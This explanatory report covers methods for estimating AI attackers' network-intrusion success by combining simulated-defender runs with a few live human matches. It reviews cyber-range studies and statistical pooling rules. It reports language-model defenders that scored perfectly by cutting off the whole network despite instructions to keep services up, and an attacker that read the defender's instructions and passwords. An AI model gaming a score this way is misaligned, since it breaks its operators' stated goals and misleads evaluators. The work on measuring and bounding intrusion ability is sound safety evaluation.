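# Combining simulated-defender runs with live human matches when measuring AI intrusion ability

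## What live matches and simulated-defender runs measure

An AI intrusion test measures whether an AI system, working without human help, can break into a computer network and reach a set goal there, such as copying a protected file or seizing an administrator's account. Evaluators run these tests on a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines that imitates a company's or ministry's network. They restore the machines to their starting state after each attempt. Governments and AI developers use the results to judge what an intruder could do with a new model.

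Many real networks have people defending them, but an undefended test range does not. An evaluator can add human defenders, which is slow and expensive, or simulate them with software and repeat the test thousands of times. A handful of live matches gives a relevant but very rough estimate of intrusion ability, while thousands of simulated runs give a steady estimate that may be wrong because software and people defend differently. Statisticians have several methods for combining the two, but whether the combination improves on the live matches alone depends mostly on how closely the simulated results follow the live ones.

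### Human and simulated defenders

In security exercises, the red team attacks and the blue team defends. The blue team reads logs and alerts, works out which ones reflect a real intrusion, isolates or shuts down the affected machines, changes stolen passwords and restores services. It also has to keep the network usable, because shutting down a server cuts off the staff who rely on it, just as an attack would. In a large organisation, a security operations centre (SOC) does this work every day.

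A live match is one trial in which the AI attacker faces a human defender or team in real time. A simulated-defender run is one trial in which the same attacker faces software instead. Each takes place in a scenario, which is a fixed combination of network, starting point, attacker goal and time limit.

A simulated defender may be a fixed script or rule, a trained policy or a language-model agent. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested a rule and a trained policy on the same range of 37 virtual machines, against an automated attack tool named Lore. Every 30 seconds a monitoring system passed new alerts to the defender, which could power off a machine or block its traffic to the rest of the network. The rule-based defender applied a countermeasure to any machine that showed a sign of attack. The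 trained policy could use the same countermeasures but had learned when to use them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software adjusts its behaviour to reduce a numerical penalty. It trained for 2 million steps in a simplified simulator before being tested on the range. The researchers also trained a second version with false and missing alerts mixed in, so that it would not treat every alert as reliable.

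A language-model agent can choose from a much wider range of actions. Following instructions in ordinary language, it reads logs, runs commands and rewrites configurations as it sees fit. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements: one agent on a machine that sits on a critical network path, a separate agent on every machine, and a single agent with full control of all the machines. They ran their scenarios first without a defender and then with one. On a military-style network, the attacker captured all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On an enterprise network, the agent reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. The attacker's success ranged from 0 to 55% across all the defended scenarios, so a simulated success rate means little unless the evaluator specifies which defender was used. Several members of the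 team work for a company that builds such agents or for the firm that supplied the ranges, which is a reason to want independent replication.

### What published tests leave out

Much of the public evidence on AI intrusion comes from ranges with no defender. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a range named The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI cautioned that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alerts, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. At the same time, AISI announced that it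 would move to ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* repeated that the ranges "currently lack" these features. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave the same warning in a joint assessment with AISI, last updated on 12 August, and added that The Last Ones contains a route deliberately put there for the attacker to find.

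AISI has added defensive tooling since July, but its hardest range still had nobody to investigate an alert and remove the intruder. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced that range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. It runs automated endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for malicious activity. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range has no SOC and no incident response by people or by AI.

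GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The range was undefended, so nobody interrupted the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Success against such a team would probably be lower, but further runs on an undefended range cannot show by how much.

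### Why live matches are scarce

Defence Cyber Marvel, the British military's main cyber exercise, illustrates what it takes to put human defenders on a range at scale. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, an account by one of the exercise's suppliers, describes more than 2,500 participants from 29 countries, including over 600 in the control centre in Singapore. Up to 40 teams defended their networks for five days in February, after optional training and connection checks, while a white team scored them on availability, detection, reporting and recovery. The attackers were human teams. If they had been AI systems, the exercise would have produced about 40 team results, which is a fair sample of defenders but a very small sample of scenarios, because all the results would have come from one storyline in one week.

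Smaller trials have the same limit. Nyberg and colleagues recruited five people with experience in log analysis to do the same job as their automated defenders. The study gathered 134 two-hour episodes, about 30 for each type of automated agent. Software can start a new episode as soon as the range has reset, including at night and at weekends, which people cannot do. An analyst will also recognise an attack they have seen before, so an evaluator cannot replay a scenario against the same person and treat the result as fresh.

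Exercises that pit AI attackers against people may not record the number an evaluator needs. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that at a Standoff exercise in Russia in October 2026, teams from banks, government, retail and other sectors spent eight hours investigating attacks by humans and by AI agents. The organisers scored how well the defenders reconstructed each attack and how much damage the imaginary business would have suffered. These scores rank the teams but do not measure how often the AI agents reached their goals against them.

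Simulated runs also require money and machine time, but an evaluator can do them without scheduling time with a SOC. AISI put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost anywhere from under $4,000 to about $500,000, and a language-model defender would add to that.

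### The live success rate

The evaluator wants to know the live success rate, which is the attacker's average chance of reaching its goal against human defenders, over a stated population of scenarios and defenders. If p(s, d) is the chance of success in scenario s against defender d, the live success rate is the average of p(s, d) over all scenario-defender pairs in the population, weighted by how common each pair is.

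The live success rate depends heavily on how each type of defender is weighted. Suppose that an attacker beats the lone administrator of a small firm 80% of the time and the SOC of a bank 20% of the time. The live success rate is 50% over a population with equal numbers of each, but 26% if nine defenders in ten are banks. Both figures are correct. Evaluators have to choose the population before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward would let them change the headline rate substantially without changing any match.

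A description of the defender population should include what the defenders could use. The five people in the Swedish study worked from one dashboard and a web form with the same two countermeasures that the software had, so they represent analysts under tight constraints, not a full SOC. At Defence Cyber Marvel, the organisers set the endpoint protection to detect attacks without blocking them, and switched off its memory scanning because it would have caught most of the attackers' implants. They lifted these limits only near the end, once the red teams had a strong foothold. This makes sense for training, but a success rate from those five days would mostly describe teams with weakened tools, mixed with results from after the limits were lifted.

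In the Zero Energy scenario, a router configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The 12 successes in 12 runs therefore came from an easier starting point than the one AISI designed. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

### A running example

The following data are invented. An evaluator drew 60 scenarios from a stated population of scenarios and did 50 simulated-defender runs in each, for a total of 3,000. For 12 of the scenarios, picked at random, the evaluator also held one live match, each against a different human team from the stated population of teams. Each live match and the average simulated result for its scenario form a matched pair.

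| Scenarios | Live result | Share of simulated runs that the attacker won | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Attacker won | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 7 | Attacker lost | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 48 | No live match | Individual shares omitted | 0.62 |

The simplest analysis uses only the live matches. With each win scored as 1 and each loss as 0, the mean is 5/12, or 0.417. This is the live-only estimate of the live success rate.

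The variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around their mean. To compute it, the evaluator squares each result's distance from the mean, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the number of results, a small correction for having estimated the mean from the same data. Here the squares add up to 2.917, and dividing by 11 gives 0.265. The standard error measures how far the mean would typically fall from the true rate if the evaluator repeated the exercise with 12 new matches. The evaluator divides the variance by the number of matches and takes the square root, √(0.265/12), which is about 0.15. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many matches, 48 instead of 12.

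A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of such repetitions. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, but it behaves badly with few matches. For an attacker with 12 wins out of 12 the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if success were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this. It keeps every candidate rate p that the data do not contradict, which for 5 wins in 12 means every p that satisfies

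|0.417 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/12).

The interval for the attacker's win rate runs from about 0.19 to 0.68, so the live matches are compatible with an attacker that wins one match in five and with one that wins two in three. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, the evaluator would need about 370 live matches. With 12 wins in 12 matches, the interval would instead run from 0.76 to 1.

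The simulated runs look far better by this standard. Their average over all 60 scenarios is 0.613, and chance variation between individual runs adds a standard error of less than 0.01. But this average measures success against the software. If human teams stop the attacker more often than the software does, 0.613 overestimates the live success rate. That error would be a bias, meaning that more data of the same kind, such as another 3,000 simulated runs, would not remove it. In the 12 matched pairs, the simulated average is 0.583 and the live average is 0.417. The average gap, live minus simulated, is −0.167, though with so few matches chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Pooling all the trials as if they were alike would give 0.612, because the live matches would barely affect the average.

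The simulated results can still carry information about the live ones, and correlation measures how much. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the attacker tends to beat people in the same scenarios where it does well against software. In the matched pairs it is about 0.59. The attacker's simulated share averaged 0.74 where it went on to win the live match and 0.47 where it lost. Correlation does not depend on the simulated level being right. If a weaker software defender raised every simulated share by 0.1, the bias would grow but the correlation would not change.

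## How simulated defenders have differed from human defenders

Before relying on simulated-defender runs, an evaluator should compare how people and software defend against the same attacker. Few published studies have tested one attacker against both. The most useful is the Swedish cyber-range study by Nyberg and colleagues, because it measured the damage from the attack separately from the disruption caused by the defence.

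### The same attacker against software and people

The range, ADS-24, imitates an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. Its machines sit in four subnets behind one firewall. Some episodes included simulated users, programs that send emails, open files and log in to other machines on a schedule, because ordinary work sets off alerts unrelated to an attack. Episodes lasted two hours, roughly the time the attack tool Lore took to reach its goals on an undefended network.

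Lore uses machine-learning models and hand-written rules, not a language model, to pick its next step from a configured list of actions. The researchers ran it in two configurations. "Guided" Lore ignored machines that were off the fastest path to a payroll server, while "Exploratory" Lore chose machines more randomly and had more actions available. Three of the five human operators faced Guided Lore and two faced Exploratory Lore, all with simulated users present.

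The defender incurs an attack cost and a defence cost, both calculated from ratings of 1 to 5 for each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every time step of an episode, each machine under Lore's control adds the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the attack cost. Each machine that the defender has switched off adds its availability rating to the defence cost, and each machine whose traffic to other subnets is blocked adds half that rating. For the payroll server, this comes to 7 points a step under Lore's control, 5 points switched off and 2.5 points blocked.

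The table gives the average costs with simulated users present. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.

| Defender | Attack cost, Guided | Defence cost, Guided | Attack cost, Exploratory | Defence cost, Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 (117) | 0 | 10,875 (546) | 0 |
| Rule-based | 1,479 (477) | 8,046 (946) | 2,050 (662) | 10,107 (1,040) |
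| Trained policy | 1,435 (590) | 11,770 (1,291) | 1,815 (454) | 12,456 (1,362) |
| Policy trained with false and missing alerts | 1,655 (122) | 4,157 (735) | 3,032 (2,150) | 5,565 (2,789) |
| Humans | 2,141 (497) | 815 (215) | 1,806 (356) | 1,069 (8) |

Against Exploratory Lore, every defender cut the attack cost by more than 70%. Guided Lore touched few valuable machines, so there was much less damage to prevent. Against it, the human operators' total cost was 2,956, about the same as doing nothing, while the rule-based defender's was 9,525, more than three times as much.

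Whether attack cost is higher against people or against the rule-based defender seems to depend on the attacker. Guided Lore did 662 points more damage against people than against the rule-based defender, while Exploratory Lore did 244 points less. If both differences are real, an evaluator who used the rule-based defender in place of people would underestimate Guided Lore and overestimate Exploratory Lore. But one of the human averages comes from three people and the other from two.

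The standard error of a difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances, each divided by its group's size. Each automated defender's 30 or so episodes covered two attackers, each with and without users, so each automated figure in the table averages about eight episodes. The standard error is about √(497²/3 + 477²/8), or 333, for Guided Lore and about √(356²/2 + 662²/8), or 344, for Exploratory Lore.

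The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small here, because two or three people give a poor estimate of how much people vary. Student's t distribution, the standard correction for small samples, gives a multiplier of about 3 for each comparison. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −300 to 1,600 points for Guided Lore and from −1,300 to 800 for Exploratory Lore, so both intervals include zero. The difference changes by 906 points between the two attackers, with a standard error of about 480, and the interval for that change also includes zero. One of the three people who faced Guided Lore had an attack cost of 1,568, close to the rule's average, so the apparent gap for that attacker comes from the other two.

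The rule-based defender caused about ten times as much disruption (defence cost) as the human defenders did against either attacker, a difference far too large to put down to chance (about 20 standard errors for Guided Lore). Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the humans' skill at ignoring false alerts. The rule and the people may have held Lore to similar levels of damage, but they did so by different means, so their similar results on this network are weak evidence that they would match on a quieter network or one with different alerts.

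These costs are also a poor measure of how often the attacker succeeded. Losing the payroll server in the last minute adds almost nothing to a defender's cost, although Lore has reached its goal. The published tables do not report how often that happened against people or software. The team has released Lore's activity logs, which record its successful actions, so other researchers may be able to calculate Lore's success rate against each defender.

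The researchers also found that a faulty attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is. In some early rounds Lore malfunctioned, and they credited its poor results to the automated defenders. They discovered the fault only when they compared those defenders with one that did nothing. After that, they began each day by running Lore without a defender to confirm that its attacks still worked. An evaluator running thousands of simulated trials needs the same check, because a similar fault could lower the simulated success rate for weeks before anyone noticed.

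### Defences that cut off the network

Language-model defenders can disrupt an attack much more than a rule with two countermeasures can. In one test in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a network of 30 machines, each containing a flag, a short file that proves the attacker got in. The attacker, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour. It captured 20 flags with no defender and between 18 and 21 with a single defender agent on one machine. It captured none when every machine had a defender agent, or when one defender agent had root access (full administrative control) to all of them.

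The defenders did this by setting the firewall on every machine to drop all traffic that no rule expressly allowed. According to the paper, this made every server unreachable. Staff and customers were locked out along with the attacker. The defenders had instructions, in capital letters, to keep the services running, but the score counted only flags, so a defender that cut off the whole network still got a perfect result.

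A human team could not defend a working company this way. The team might disconnect part of the network during a serious incident, but it would have to justify the outage and end it. If an evaluator ignores availability, some simulated defences will succeed in ways that would never appear in a live match, and the attacker will look weaker than it is.

If a simulated defender blocks all traffic in some runs, the evaluator cannot correct the attacker's measured success rate by discarding those runs. Suppose the defender blocks all traffic in 40 of 100 runs and the attacker wins 30 of the other 60. The recorded success rate is 30%, and discarding the 40 runs raises it to 50%. But if the defender blocked traffic mainly when an attack was going well, the remaining 60 runs were easier to defend, and 50% is still too low. The evaluator has to rerun the trials with a defender that cannot block all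 traffic or that loses if services go down.

An earlier experiment shows how much a requirement to keep services running can change a defender's score. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between two AI teams. On each team, one agent defended a vulnerable machine and another attacked the opponent's identical machine, while the platform checked whether the services stayed up. The defending agents fixed at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of cases. In 23.9% of cases they fixed one and also kept the services fully available, and in 15.2% they did both and the opponent never got in. The last figure includes cases in which the opponent never found a way to attack, so it doesn't measure defensive skill alone. The experiment had no human defenders, but the drop from 54.3% to 23.9% suggests that a large share of a software defender's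 apparent success can come from actions that break the service.

The other results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are less solid than the headline figures. The results table gives one outcome for each arrangement, and the researchers warn that defences vary between runs and need statistical evaluation. On the enterprise network, the 45% reduction is a fall from 11 captured machines to 6. Without a defender, the attacker captured 11 machines in one session and 6 in another, in which some workstations crashed. Chance and technical faults can therefore produce a difference as large as the one attributed to the defender, although the defended attack also took about three times as long.

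On the military-style network, the attacker facing a defender captured nothing in just under seven hours, and the researchers then stopped the run because it was making no progress. The attacker with no defender captured 3 machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours, and needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all its target machines. The network's existing protections, strong passwords and limits on login attempts, also explain part of the attacker's failure against a defender. When a smaller model took over the defence, it never detected the attacker and put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, but the attacker still captured nothing.

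The team declares no competing interests, but all nine members are affiliated with Alias Robotics, whose agent software ran both sides, or with CYBER RANGES, which supplied the enterprise and military-style networks. There were so few runs that outsiders have little to check the results against.

### Other comparisons of people and software

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had many more human participants but a much simpler task. They recruited 83 software and IT workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the results of the 80 who finished. Each played 40 rounds as the defender in a game on a diagram with six nodes, which stood for vulnerabilities in a cloud system and held data of differing value. In each round the defender protected one node and the attacker attacked one, capturing it unless the defender had chosen the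 same node. The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error which nodes gave the highest rewards. Two automated defenders played the same game over 40 simulated sessions each. One learned only from its rewards, and the other also predicted the attacker's next move.

People protected more of the data's value than the automated defenders did in the first ten rounds and the last twenty, but less in rounds 11 to 20. An evaluator who looked only at those middle rounds would have ranked the two in the opposite order from one who looked only at the last twenty. The attacker also changed its behavior, picking targets at random about two-thirds of the time at first but only 8% of the time in the last ten rounds.

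These differences are not firm evidence that one kind of defender is better. The gaps were small, the scores overlapped at every stage, and Aref and colleagues present the comparison between people and software as descriptive. The scoring also left little room for a difference. A defender can lose at most one node in six per round, so if the nodes are equally valuable, even the worst possible defender would protect 83% of the data. Human defenders averaged about 85% and 86% in the two versions of the game.

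Human and automated defenders differed more clearly in behaviour than in score. People tended to stay with a node after a successful defence and leave it after a failure. Someone choosing at random would pick the same node again one time in six (17%). In the two versions of the game, people did so 36% and 27% of the time after a success, but only 13% and 8% after a failure. The automated defenders showed no comparable pattern and concentrated on fewer nodes. The participants were online workers playing a short game, so the percentages are weak evidence of how staff in a security operations centre would behave. But the results show that people and software can get similar average scores while giving the attacker different patterns to exploit.

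In a third comparison, at the Standoff exercise, an automated product named MaxPatrol O2 investigated the same attacks as the human SOC teams. According to Antipov, the organisers did not publish comparable scores for the two, so outsiders cannot calculate how much their performance differed.

None of these studies reports a language-model attacker's success rate against both human and software defenders on the same network. They are more useful for explaining why the two rates might differ.

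### What raises or lowers the simulated success rate

Software defenders differ from people in several ways, some of which make the software harder for the attacker to beat and some easier. The gap is the live result minus the simulated one, so differences of the first kind raise it and those of the second kind lower it. In the running example the average gap is −0.167, so the software was the easier opponent, if the difference is real. A gap near zero would not prove that the software defends as people do, because two large errors can cancel.

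**Penalty for downtime.** A defender that isn't penalized for outages can cut off a machine at the first suspicion, or before there is any. This lowers the attacker's success rate in simulation compared with live matches. Penalizing downtime helps only if the defender responds to the penalty sensibly. The first trained policy on ADS-24 learned in a simulator that penalized downtime, but it still had the highest defence costs in the study. One likely reason is that the simulator produced no false alerts. On the range, with simulated users present, the chance of a false alert at each time step averaged 3.3% for each type of attack step. The second policy did train with false alerts, but at a rate of only 1%.

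**Reaction to false alerts.** A defender that acts on every alert will shut out some real attacks early, which lowers the attacker's success, but it also wastes time on false alerts. The ADS-24 software could take only one action per 30-second step, so a false alert could delay its response to a real one. When the researchers added simulated users, the attack cost rose by between 53% and 98% for the rule-based defender and the first trained policy, depending on the attacker. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore gained time while the software dealt with false alerts. The policy trained with false alerts did not show this rise. False alerts can therefore lower the simulated success rate if the defender disables most of the network, or raise it if the defender falls behind. Human analysts also miss real alerts when there are too many false ones, but the study did not test people on a network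 without users.

Unlike human defenders, simulated defenders can read new alerts every few seconds without breaks. This should lower attackers' success rate in simulated runs, especially for attacks that must finish before anyone responds. But detecting an attack quickly helps only if the defender then responds well. On the enterprise network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the smaller defender model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6, took about two hours. The smaller model still lost 11 machines, as many as in the worst session without a defender, because it left the original passwords in place. Opus 4.6 had changed them and lost 6.

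The language-model defenders on the enterprise and military-style networks started with network diagrams, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring systems. A company's own SOC would normally have all this and would also know which odd-looking activity is routine, while a visiting team on an unfamiliar range may have much less. A well-briefed agent therefore lowers the attacker's simulated success rate relative to a visiting team, but may raise it relative to an experienced in-house team. The automated defenders on ADS-24 also benefited from knowledge of the attacker, Lore. To build the software that passed alerts to these defenders, the researchers ran Lore for a week and sorted the alerts that appeared, which they acknowledge introduced some bias. Fitting the alert filter to Lore in this way probably lowered Lore's success rate, although the filter still let through many false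 alerts.

In the enterprise and military-style tests, the simulated defender had a 30-minute head start on the attacker, which it used to remove old malware, change passwords or add firewall rules. If the people defending in a live match have to start when the attacker does, the head start lowers the attacker's success rate in simulated runs for reasons unrelated to the difference between people and software. It can also turn a test of incident response into a test of preparation, because the defender has little to respond to if its early changes keep the attacker out. On the 30-machine network, the defender agents needed at most 15 minutes for their initial hardening, while an attacker facing no defender took 22 minutes to capture its first flag.

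**Fixed habits.** The automated defenders on ADS-24 always took the same action given the same information. An attacker that can learn between runs, or whose developers tune it against the defender, can find a sequence of steps that such a defender never stops and repeat it, which raises the simulated success rate. An attacker that starts afresh each run has less chance to exploit the pattern, though the defender still has the same blind spot every time. Language-model defenders vary more from run to run. Human defenders also have habits, as the node-guarding game shows, but the evaluator cannot assume they are the same as the simulated defender's.

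Faults in a language-model defender or its setup can also make an attack easier. In one early run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the two to separate machines. In a later run, the smaller defender model disabled password logins before setting up another way in, which locked it out and left the network undefended from the fourth hour. Human teams also make serious mistakes, but they don't usually keep all their passwords in a file the attacker can read. Such faults raise the attacker's success rate in simulation, and an evaluator who sees only the final result may attribute the increase to the attacker's skill.

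## How much bias a few live matches can tolerate or detect

Pooling the two kinds of trial as if they were alike gives an estimate of 0.61 in the running example. If we treat the 3,012 trials as independent, the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/3,012), or 0.009, and the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.63. The interval from the live trials alone ran from 0.19 to 0.68, so pooling appears to make the estimate more than ten times as precise.

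That precision is overstated because it treats runs in the same scenario as independent. The 50 runs in a scenario share one network and one goal, so after the first 10, the other 40 add little information about other scenarios. Across the 12 matched scenarios, the attacker's simulated share has a standard deviation of 0.23. If the other 48 vary as much, the standard error over all 60 is about 0.23/√60, or 0.03, and the interval widens to about 0.55 to 0.67.

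The wider interval still estimates success against the software rather than against human defenders, so it takes no account of bias. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they add patients from an earlier study to the control group of a new trial. In the simulations in *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, pooling raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect by 11.2% when the two groups of patients were alike. When the groups differed, pooling produced false positives in 7.2% to 42.2% of trials, instead of the intended 5%.

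### The break-even rule

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it measures bias and chance variation on one scale. Bias here is the simulated rate minus the live rate, so it is positive when the simulated defender is easier to beat than the human one.

The live-only estimate has no bias if the evaluator draws scenarios and teams at random from the stated population. Its mean squared error is just its variance, p(1 − p)/n for a live success rate p and n matches. The simulated average has almost no variance after thousands of runs, so its mean squared error is roughly the squared bias. The simulated average is therefore the better estimate only if

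|bias| < √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is the standard error of the live-only estimate. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, derived the same threshold for a small randomised trial and a large set of patient records. Below it, pooling the two sources is better than using the trial alone, and above it the trial alone is better.

The second and third columns of the table give this limit for different numbers of live matches. The last column gives the bias that a standard test would detect 80% of the time.

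| Live matches | Break-even bias, live rate 50% | Break-even bias, live rate 20% or 80% | Bias detected 80% of the time, live rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Variation in the simulated average between scenarios hardly changes these limits. In the running example, it adds 0.0009 to the mean squared error, which lowers the 12-match limit from 0.144 to 0.141.

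The amount of bias an evaluator can tolerate depends on how many live matches they can run, as well as on the simulator. A simulated defender with a bias of 0.10 gives a better estimate than 12 live matches but a worse one than 30.

### Detecting a harmful bias

An evaluator has to estimate the bias by comparing the simulated average with the live matches. Under the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the two rates differ if they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. The test's power is the chance of detecting a real difference.

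Suppose the bias is exactly one standard error, the point at which the simulated average stops being the better estimate. The test then finds a significant difference only if chance pushes the observed difference up by another 0.96 standard errors or, more rarely, far in the other direction, which happens about 17% of the time. More live matches don't raise that figure, because the break-even bias shrinks as fast as the standard error does.

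A looser test would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. To detect a bias of one standard error 80% of the time, the evaluator would have to accept a false alarm in about 68% of cases with no bias.

Larger biases are easier to detect, but 12 live matches are still too few to detect a bias of 0.20 reliably. If the simulated rate is 0.613 and the live rate is 0.413, the evaluator needs about 47 live matches for 80% power. Testing the average gap within matched pairs cancels some of the variation between scenarios. With the spread in the running example, this lowers the number needed to about 35, though 12 pairs give only a rough estimate of that spread. The paired test also finds no significant difference in the running example, where the average gap is −0.167, with a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.10.

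### Testing first and pooling if no difference appears

Many analysts would still run the test. If the difference is significant, they use the live matches alone. Otherwise, they pool them with the simulated runs. Statisticians call this test-then-pool.

In the running example, an exact test of 5 wins in 12 against a rate of 61.3% gives a p-value of about 0.23. An attacker with a true live rate of 61.3% would produce a result at least this unlikely nearly a quarter of the time. The evaluator therefore pools the live and simulated results and reports 61%. With 12 matches, the evaluator would report the same rate after any result from 4 wins (33%) to 10 wins (83%).

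The next table shows how the rule performs for five possible live rates, treating the simulated rate as known to be 0.613. The last three columns give the root mean squared error, the typical size of the error.

| Live success rate | Bias | Test finds a difference | Error, live matches only | Error, always pool | Error, test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.613 | 0 | 4% | 0.14 | Under 0.01 | 0.06 |
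| 0.513 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.413 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.313 | 0.30 | 45% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.213 | 0.40 | 76% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

At a bias of 0.20, using the test to decide whether to pool does as badly as always pooling. In 80% of repetitions the evaluator would pool and publish an interval of about 0.59 to 0.63, although the true rate is 0.413. The other 20% are little better, because the test finds a difference almost only when the attacker has won 3 matches or fewer. The live-only estimates in those repetitions therefore average about 0.21, half the true rate.

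The damage is limited, because a large enough bias becomes obvious and the evaluator stops pooling. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of medical trials that reuse earlier control patients, describes a similar limit on false positives. As the two groups of patients become more different, the false positive rate under test-then-pool rises only to a limit, while under some other methods it approaches 100%.

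*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), another medical review, criticises the rule on several grounds. A small trial may lack the power to detect bias, so analysts may pool the data when they should not. When the test does find a difference, they discard all the outside data, including any that might be useful. The yes-or-no decision also does not account for the size of the difference.

The evaluator also can't repair the interval afterwards with a standard method. Yang, Zeng and Wang (2020), in *Elastic Integrative Analysis of Randomized Trial and Real-World Data*, studied a test-then-pool estimate designed to combine a lung-cancer trial of about 300 patients with a national cancer database. They showed that when the bias is small or absent, the estimate follows a non-normal mixture of two distributions, one for each outcome of the test. Using half the data for the test and half for the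 estimate doesn't help, because the outcome of the test still varies by chance. The ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the data, also fails because the estimate jumps whenever the test result changes. The researchers instead built an interval that accounts for the test.

Another version of test-then-pool uses an equivalence test, in which the analyst assumes that the two rates differ by at least some margin and pools only if the data rule that out. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) gives margins of 0.25 or 0.30 standard deviations, at which the two groups' distributions overlap by about 90%. When the live win rate is near 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so these margins are about 12.5 and 15 percentage points.

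To pool the live and simulated results at the 5% level, the evaluator needs the difference between their observed rates to lie inside the margin by at least 1.645 standard errors. With 12 matches, 1.645 standard errors is 0.24, which is more than either margin, so the evaluator would never pool, even if the observed rates were identical. Pooling becomes possible at about 31 matches with the wider margin. To pool 80% of the time with an unbiased simulator, the evaluator would need about 95 matches with the wider margin and 137 with the narrower one.

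Loosening the equivalence test allows some pooling again, but it also brings back the risk of pooling biased data. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025), a simulation study, tried equivalence tests at significance levels of 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, the analyst pools whenever the observed difference falls inside the margin, with no allowance for chance.

### Giving each estimate a partial weight

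An evaluator doesn't have to choose between all the simulated runs and none. Let w be the weight on the simulated average and 1 − w the weight on the live one. If the simulated variance is negligible and v is the variance of the live-only estimate, the weight that minimises the mean squared error is

w = v / (bias² + v).

At the break-even bias this is one half, and the combined estimate has half the mean squared error of either estimate alone. An evaluator who knew the size of the bias could therefore gain something from any simulator, though very little from a very biased one.

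An evaluator who doesn't know the bias has to put an estimate of it into the formula. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues studied the simplest estimate, the observed difference between the two averages, in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022). In the running example the difference is 0.196 and v is 0.022, so w is about 0.36 and the combined estimate is 0.49.

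Chen and colleagues instead correct the simulated average before combining it with the live one, subtracting only the part of the observed difference that exceeds a chosen number of standard errors. With the smaller of the two thresholds in their simulations, the evaluator would subtract about 0.08 and arrive at 0.53. Subtracting the whole difference would only reproduce the live-only estimate (0.613 − 0.196 = 0.417). A correction from matched pairs avoids this problem by using the simulated results for the same 12 scenarios.

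The same data give 0.61 with test-then-pool, 0.53 with Chen and colleagues' method, 0.49 with the plug-in weight and 0.42 with the live matches alone. The results differ because each method rests on a different guess about the bias, and 12 matches provide little information about its size.

### Why no method always wins

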